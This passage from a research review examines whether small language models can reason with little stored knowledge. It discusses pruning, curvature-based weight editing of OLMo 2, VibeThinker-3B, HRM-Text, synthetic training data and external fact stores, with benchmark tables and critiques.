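Of these experiments, this one came closest to bringing a small model level with a large one, but the match is limited. Both models scored almost 100% on the timing questions, which leaves no room for a difference, and the Qwen model scored 9 points lower in mathematics. R1 also uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the two models differ much less in computation than in size. Qwen improved by training on the larger model's solutions, not by losing knowledge.

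Pruning, by contrast, hurt hard mathematics more than knowledge. Removing half the distilled Llama's weights cut its AIME score by about two-thirds and its MuSiQue score by half. The pruned Llama, with roughly 35 billion weights left, still had more knowledge than the unpruned Qwen model with 32 billion, so training data matters as well as the number of weights.

Pruning may have hurt mathematics so much, while performance on Jin and colleagues' tasks survived, because mathematics solutions are long. If pruning added an average of one fatal mistake per 5,000 tokens, a one-word answer would almost never contain one, but a 5,000-token solution would avoid them only about 37% of the time. That alone would lower a score of 65.6% to about 24%.

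### Editing weights by their curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, looked for a way to separate memorised knowledge from everything else in a model, which pruning of this kind does not try to do. Their method, described in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, uses curvature, which measures how sharply the training penalty rises when the weights shift slightly in a given direction.

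Suppose a shift in one direction raises the penalty by 0.1 on each of 1,000 texts, because the model uses that direction for all of them. A shift in another direction raises it by 20 on one memorised passage and has no effect on the other 999 texts. The second shift raises the average penalty by only 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the first. Directions in which a shift barely changes the average penalty are therefore good candidates for memorised material.

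Measuring the curvature for every combination of weights would take far too much computation, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. For each matrix of weights W, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and calculated two averages:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the list of numbers entering the matrix, and g records how the penalty would change if each number leaving it changed. The main directions of A are v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. The main directions of G are u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Each pair of directions picks out one component of the matrix:

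size of the component = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

estimated curvature = λᵢ × μⱼ

The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two matrices in each of three MLP layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. The calculation needed no list of passages to forget, but they used some memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

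For comparison, they used BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns which weights to switch off so that a model forgets a given list of passages. Each edit worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to about 23. The table shows accuracy on some of the tests.

| Test | Original model | After the curvature edit | After BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
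| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Less common facts, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia, with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Logical deduction with seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% | 36.0% |
| True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
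| Sorting words | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0.4% |
| Judging statements about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

In Merullo and colleagues' summary, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score for logic, 93% to 99% for questions with a source text, 74% to 86% for facts from memory, 66% to 74% for mathematics and 3% to 16% for recitation. The full results broadly agree, but the differences between categories are less clear. The model kept only 40% of its score for multi-step arithmetic. Its score for counting objects, which sounds like a simple reasoning task, fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. The improvement on true-or-false expressions is about 12 more correct answers out of 250, which could be partly luck.

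The edited model's errors in mathematics often seem to have been errors of calculation. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares this with people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues leave open another possibility, that arithmetic depends on precise mechanisms that the model needs for few texts. The weight directions involved would then look flat on average even though the model had not memorised the answers.

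The curvature edit also affected some kinds of fact more than others. Accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%. The edit removes knowledge that few texts use, which may or may not be the knowledge that interferes with a new meaning. The usual value of π appears in many texts, so the edit might well leave it intact. Merullo and colleagues did not test redefinitions, and they do not claim that the edit fully removes memories, which may return with further training.

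A more targeted approach is to remove chosen facts. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, trained a model with 500 million parameters to answer questions about 15 cities and their countries only when the prompt supplied the answer. Recall from memory fell from 100% to 0%, while the trained model answered every question correctly when the prompt supplied the answer. When they trained the model to use the prompt but did not penalise recall, it still remembered 95% of the facts. A small model can therefore lose a fact and still read it from a prompt, at least for the few facts used in this training. The model that lost the facts also began to write out more steps in mathematics problems, but Peng and colleagues say they have not established that forgetting caused this.

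### Separate abilities or different sensitivity to damage

A model can keep an ability after losing many weights even if that ability is not separate from the ones it loses. Suppose a model stores each of 1,000 facts in one place and has five spare copies of the mechanism for reading an answer from a prompt, any one of which is enough. If random damage destroys each fact and each copy with the probability shown, the results are as follows.

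| Chance of destroying each item | Facts lost, on average | Chance of losing every copy of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 600 | 8% |
| 70% | 700 | 17% |

The facts start to disappear immediately and the mechanism nearly always survives, even though the two could be mixed together throughout the network. This could explain Jin and colleagues' results. Their tasks also differ in difficulty, so a pruned model might recall most facts less reliably before it failed at an easier task like copying.

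The two edits to OLMo 2 are better evidence of separation because they damaged different abilities. The curvature edit hurt arithmetic and recall but left word sorting and judgements about sport almost unchanged, while BalancedSubnet did the reverse. If some tasks were simply more fragile than others, edits that did similar damage overall should have hurt the same tasks. However, BalancedSubnet sometimes made the model repeat a meaningless word, which could account for some of the damage.

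Even so, the curvature edit seems to separate what a model uses often from what it uses rarely. It does not separate facts from reasoning, since calculation, which most people would count as part of reasoning, fell further than the recall of facts, and many common facts survived. This division might be useful for a reasoning core, which would keep common knowledge about instruments and gifts while losing the names of company directors. But the model would need another way to do arithmetic, and it might still anchor on the usual meaning of π.

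None of the deletions or edits made a small model reason as well as a large one. They were not a fair test of whether a small model could, because they removed knowledge after training had finished and did not replace it. The idea of a reasoning core assumes that a model with less to memorise could use the spare capacity for something better. To do that, the model must either keep training after the knowledge is removed or never store it.

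## Small models built to reason with little stored knowledge

Karpathy described his "cognitive core" in a post on 27 June 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*. It would be a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopaedic knowledge for capability and runs all the time on a personal computer.

Karpathy explained his reasons later that year in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks next-token prediction has two unrelated effects, giving a model knowledge and building the machinery for in-context learning and problem-solving. He wants to keep the machinery and have the model look up most of the facts. He also thinks poor memory helps people because it makes them look for general patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice.

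### What a model might gain by knowing less

Part of the appeal of small models is that they need less computation. An ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token it writes, including weights that store facts irrelevant to the task. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke asks why a model should have to calculate with the order of the kings of England to find the most important email in an inbox. Looking up the occasional fact would take much less computation, and a small enough model could run on a phone.

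Facts also take up space in a model. Research cited in *KARLA* (2026) puts a model's capacity at about 2 bits of fact per parameter, so 3 billion parameters could hold at most about 750 megabytes. A small model might reason better if it gave up some facts and used the space for reasoning. This is a stronger claim than that a small model is cheaper to run than a large one.

Karpathy also thinks that memory distracts models, and that they might do better in situations unlike anything on the internet if they had memorised less. This claim is the most directly relevant to redefined symbols.

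Karpathy would keep some knowledge in the model. He says a model that had to look up every fact could not think for itself, so it would need a basic curriculum without the esoteric details. He guesses that about a billion parameters would be enough, and that developers would probably distil the model from a much better one. In a 2024 comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy said that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. Developers need large models to rewrite that text, so models would have to get larger before they could get smaller.

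### VibeThinker-3B

The small model with the most striking results so far is VibeThinker-3B, from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *VibeThinker-3B*) made it only by post-training Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter base model for programming. They removed no knowledge from the base model.

Xu and colleagues began with mathematics problems that had reliable answers and programming problems that had reliable tests, and rewrote them to produce many more. Stronger "teacher" models solved each new problem several times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as correct. They kept several solutions to each problem and trained the small model to predict them. A second round of training used only solutions at least 5,000 tokens long, and only for problems that their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had got wrong in at least three-quarters of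 its attempts.

Reinforcement learning followed, on mathematics, then programming, then science. A problem that the model always solves teaches it little, and so does one that it never solves. The researchers therefore gave each problem the weight

w = exp(−γD)

where D is zero if half the model's attempts succeed and grows as the success rate moves towards 0% or 100%, and γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, they collected correct solutions from these three stages, trained a single model on them, and gave it further practice at following instructions.

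The table compares the result with those of other models. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, OJBench has difficult programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
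| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | 91.7 | 83.1 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

In competition mathematics, VibeThinker-3B is about level with a model more than 200 times its size. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than 3 percentage points, and the top scores are too close to the maximum to separate strong models. IMO-AnswerBench is more informative. VibeThinker trailed DeepSeek on it by about eight problems in 400. Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the rival models' scores come from various reports and leaderboards rather than one shared test set-up, so small differences mean little.

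VibeThinker also did well on programming problems too new for its base model to have seen. Xu and colleagues used 32 problems from LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, with four attempts at each. VibeThinker passed all the hidden tests on 123 of the 128 attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 127 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Does reasoning compress better than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain these results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They suggest that reasoning about problems with checkable answers relies on a few reusable skills, such as searching for a solution, keeping track of constraints and correcting mistakes. These skills could fit into relatively few parameters. General knowledge consists of a very large number of separate facts and concepts, so a model needs many parameters to cover it. The 12-point gap between VibeThinker and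 DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond is their main evidence for the claim about general knowledge.

Size alone does not explain that gap. Qwen3.5-4B has only a third more parameters than VibeThinker and scored 6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, though much lower in mathematics. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, scored 81.9%, almost the same as DeepSeek. VibeThinker's base model specialised in code and its post-training concentrated on mathematics and programming, which probably explains some of its weakness in science.

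VibeThinker also trailed on OJBench, a test of hard programming where general knowledge should matter little. It scored 10 points below DeepSeek and 20 below Gemini 3 Pro. Either hard programming needs more parameters than the hypothesis suggests, or VibeThinker's training covered programming less well than mathematics.

Another of Xu and colleagues' experiments supports them better. They had VibeThinker write 32 solutions to each problem, pick out five important claims from each solution, and check those claims. A solution's vote then counted as

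(share of its claims that passed)⁵

so a solution with one failed claim had only about a third of the weight of a solution with none. This cut the share of wrong answers by about half on AIME 2026 and by 18% on IMO-AnswerBench, but by only 9% on GPQA-Diamond. Extra reasoning should help less when the model's problem is a missing fact.

Broader evidence comes from Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, who gave 15 models multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Each model answered once immediately and once after reasoning. Yang and colleagues counted the accuracy of the immediate answers as knowledge and measured reasoning by the change:

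reasoning gain = wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled

For example, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got 53.9% of the questions right when it answered immediately. Reasoning corrected its answers to 13.8% of the questions but made its correct answers to another 17.7% wrong, so its score fell to 50.0%. The table shows three models from Meta's Llama series.

| Parameters | Right immediately | Reasoning gain |
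|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 35.1% | 0.1 points |
| 8 billion | 60.3% | 5.4 points |
| 70 billion | 81.1% | 1.3 points |

Yang and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size improves its knowledge more than its reasoning, and that most of the improvement in reasoning comes between about 1 and 8 billion parameters. This fits the hypothesis, but the measure is biased against large models. A model that answers 81% of questions correctly without reasoning has few mistakes left to correct, and these are probably on the hardest questions.

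They also conclude that small models lose right answers by overthinking. The smallest Llama model changed 52.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 7.2% for the largest. However, many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that could reliably answer 13% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 35%. If it then guessed again on the same questions, it would lose about 46% of its right answers.

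One comparison suggests that training matters more than size. An ordinary Qwen model with 32 billion parameters corrected 33.9% of its wrong answers when it reasoned, and the 3-billion-parameter version corrected 35.9%. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, corrected 54.6%.

### Training from scratch on selected text

VibeThinker's base model had already trained on trillions of tokens, so its success doesn't show how much of that text a model needs to reason. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 40 billion different tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. Training took 46 hours on 16 graphics processors and cost about $1,472.

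HRM-Text never trained on ordinary web pages or books. Its training text consisted of instructions and questions paired with answers, and the training penalty covered only the answers:

−log p(answer | question)

The model is also unusual in passing its internal numbers repeatedly through two groups of layers, with three steps of a "fast" group before each step of a "slow" one. Each token therefore takes about four times as much computation as in an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. In the table, MMLU covers school and university subjects, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

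| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 64.5% | 53.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 58.0% | 77.7% | 48.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 65.8% | 75.5% | 40.0% |

HRM-Text did best in mathematics and was competitive on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that a compact model can learn to reason without memorising as many facts. They suggest adding a separate store of knowledge later.

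HRM-Text had an advantage in the comparison because its training text resembled the tests. One of its sources, FLAN, includes practice questions from several standard benchmarks. Wang and colleagues checked for copied test questions and found a possible effect only on DROP, a reading test, where the model scored 81.1% on questions with no overlap with its training text and 85.5% on those with the most. Practice on similar questions could still explain a good deal of the model's scores, even though copying explains little.

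They also trained 1-billion-parameter models with some of the changes left out, using about the same amount of computation for each.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that predicts questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| The same, predicting only answers | 47.7% | 69.8% | 47.0% |
| The same, with attention in both directions within the question | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
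| HRM-Text, with all these changes and the repeated layers | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

The changes in HRM-Text raised MMLU scores by 20 points and MATH scores by 21. If they had mainly improved reasoning at the expense of knowledge, MMLU scores should have risen much less. HRM-Text therefore provides stronger evidence for more efficient training than for the separability of reasoning and knowledge.

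HRM-Text also drew on SYNTH, a collection of artificial exercises from the French company Pleias. Pleias used smaller specialised models to generate the exercises from 50,000 Wikipedia articles on important subjects (*SYNTH*, 2025). The model writing an exercise is often given the answer or a source text, and it produces the reasoning that someone without the answer might go through. Some exercises supply up to ten sources and ask for an answer based on them. For arithmetic, Pleias varied the numbers in about 3,000 problems so that memorising an answer would not help.

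Pleias trained two models on fewer than 200 billion tokens of these exercises. Baguettotron, with 321 million parameters, led the models in its class on MMLU, GSM8K and a test of finding facts across documents. Monad, with 56 million, did better than guessing. The 50,000 articles are close to the basic curriculum Karpathy has in mind, because Pleias chose which facts its models would learn rather than trying to avoid facts altogether. Nobody has shown whether the models would reason better or worse with a tenth as many articles.

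In *building a cognitive core 1*, Saponati tested rewritten training text more directly. He trained models with 0.8 billion parameters on a collection of mathematical text, either in its original form or rewritten in one of three ways. One rewrite added explicit thinking steps, another turned documents into explanations from first principles, and the third rephrased documents for a small model. A Qwen model of the same size did the rewriting, so no large teacher model was directly involved.

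He measured how much worked examples in the prompt helped each model:

gain(k) = accuracy with k examples − accuracy with none

All three rewritten forms increased the gain on GSM8K and on a set of 500 harder problems, even with randomly chosen examples. The models reached the original model's final accuracy with 2.5 to 6 times fewer training tokens. Most of the improvement remained when answers in any format were accepted, so the models had learned more than how to present an answer.

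This experiment is the closest of these to in-context learning, and the result is encouraging. But the examples were ordinary mathematics, which the models had already trained on, so they may have helped the models recall familiar methods. The Qwen model that rewrote the text had also been trained on a much larger collection, and its rewrites may have included some knowledge from it. Saponati leaves open how much of the gain came from this.

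### Keeping facts outside the model

None of these models tests whether having less to memorise frees capacity for better reasoning. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They moved specific facts into a database of 54.6 million entries, then trained models with up to 382 million parameters on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text.

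In the altered text, a sentence about Napoleon's birth contains a request to look up the date, followed by the date itself. The model is trained to predict the next token as usual, except that the loss leaves out every token that came from the database. The model learns when to look up Napoleon's date of birth and how to continue once it has the answer, but it isn't trained to predict the date. It still learns general knowledge, such as the fact that people have mothers and birthplaces.

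To test factual accuracy, Zhao and colleagues had the models write short biographies and measured the share of claims that a trusted source supported. The 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and training. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The small model could consult its database while Llama 2 relied on memorised facts, so these results show the benefit of looking facts up, not better reasoning.

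The more relevant result is that the model with the database did about as well as the ordinary one on five tests of general language understanding. If moving facts out of the model had freed a useful amount of capacity, its scores might have improved. But the evidence is weak either way, because the models were very small and had little training, and Zhao and colleagues included the tests only to check that moving the facts had done no harm.

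Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, 2025) kept facts in weights but loaded only a few of those weights at a time. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 broad groups, then split each group into 16 repeatedly until they had 65,536 small groups. Each group, broad or small, could have its own block of weights. For each question, the software finds the closest group at each level and adds those groups' blocks to a small "anchor" model that is always in use.

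During training, a block changes only when the model processes documents from its group, so text on other subjects cannot overwrite it. The memory bank helped most with rare facts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the right atomic number for only 17% of the least-mentioned chemical elements. With about 10% more parameters from the memory bank, it gave the right number for 83%. On tests that depend on specific knowledge, a 160-million-parameter anchor improved from 34.1% to 40.3%, about the same as an ordinary model with 410 million. Pouransari and colleagues left improving the anchor's reasoning for later work.

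A model that has to look things up must be able to use what it finds, and small models seem to be worse at this. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that small reasoning models more often lack the knowledge a problem needs and benefit less from a relevant hint. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), retrieved text raised the probability of the right answer most in smaller, less-trained models, but raised accuracy most in larger, better-trained ones.

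Those two results are compatible. Retrieved text might raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 20% in a small model and from 45% to 55% in a large one. The right answer is then twenty times as likely in the small model, but the model may still give a different one.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters to answer from supplied documents and quote the passages they used (*Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*). On two tests that require combining facts from several documents, these models did better than other models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and were competitive with Qwen2.5 7B.

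### Objections and replies

Goedecke doubts that developers can separate reasoning from facts so cleanly. People learn a method from concrete examples and can apply it more generally only after a lot of practice. If language models learn the same way, removing the examples could remove the method. The curvature edit to OLMo 2 gives this worry some support, since it damaged arithmetic more than the recall of facts. Karpathy's basic curriculum would partly address the worry by keeping many common examples and dropping only obscure ones, though no one knows which examples a model can lose and still reason well.

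Broad concepts may also need many parameters. Goedecke cites research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". The Gigamuru example suggests that using new words also depends on broad concepts. VibeThinker's results don't refute this objection, because competition mathematics uses few everyday concepts.

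VibeThinker learned from solutions by stronger teacher models, and several of HRM-Text's sources contain solutions written by larger models. Karpathy would not regard this as a problem, since he expects a reasoning core to come from a better model. A small model that can solve olympiad problems has that skill wherever it came from. Reliance on larger models is a stronger objection to the idea that a model reasons better because it has less stored knowledge. VibeThinker was never compared with a version that had more knowledge and the same post-training, so nothing suggests that having less knowledge helped it.

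Raschka notes a similar gap in the evidence about training. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the process with each stage left out, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the teachers' solutions and how much from reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues propose training with rewards from the start, which would remove the need for teachers, but they have tried this only on small artificial tasks.

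Contest problems are also narrow, since they state nearly everything the solver needs and have answers a program can check. Xu and colleagues accept this, and say their model does not replace large general-purpose ones. According to Raschka, its developers recommend it for mathematics, programming and science problems with checkable answers, and did not train it to use tools. In that respect it is far from Karpathy's proposal, in which a model looks up facts it lacks.

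Finally, Goedecke argues that people will usually prefer a larger model if it is more capable. People once thought that running GPT-3.5 on a phone would be transformative. Small models now outperform it, yet they remain mostly toys or parts of larger systems. This is an objection to how useful a reasoning core would be, not to whether one is possible, and it is weaker where cost or privacy rules out a large model.

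### New meanings remain untested

None of the published tests of VibeThinker-3B, HRM-Text and Saponati's models use invented or redefined words. Strong contest scores therefore do not show that these models learn new meanings from a prompt better than other models do.

The scores provide some indirect evidence. Competition problems often introduce their own notation, such as a made-up operation on two numbers, and a solver has to apply the definition correctly over many steps. VibeThinker can evidently do this. But the notation seldom conflicts with a familiar meaning, so solving these problems is more like using an invented word than accepting that π is 462. VibeThinker also scored 93.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, but those instructions concern things like format and keywords rather than the meanings of symbols.

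It would be easy to test whether training on less text made new meanings easier for HRM-Text to learn. The model scored 72.4% on WinoGrande with ordinary words, and WinoDict already provides versions of such questions with invented words and with familiar words redefined. The test would compare HRM-Text on both versions with an ordinary model that has a similar WinoGrande score.

VibeThinker may show anchoring because its post-training contained many mathematical solutions, nearly all of which would have used π in the usual way. Instruction training made Flan-PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels, and extensive training on standard notation could have a similar effect. But training on long solutions may also have taught VibeThinker to check the conditions of a problem carefully, which would help it detect a redefinition.

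Moving facts out of the weights would not necessarily solve the problem either. If a user redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, a model with an external database might look up π and retrieve 3.14159. Both values would then be in the prompt, and the model would still have to choose between them.
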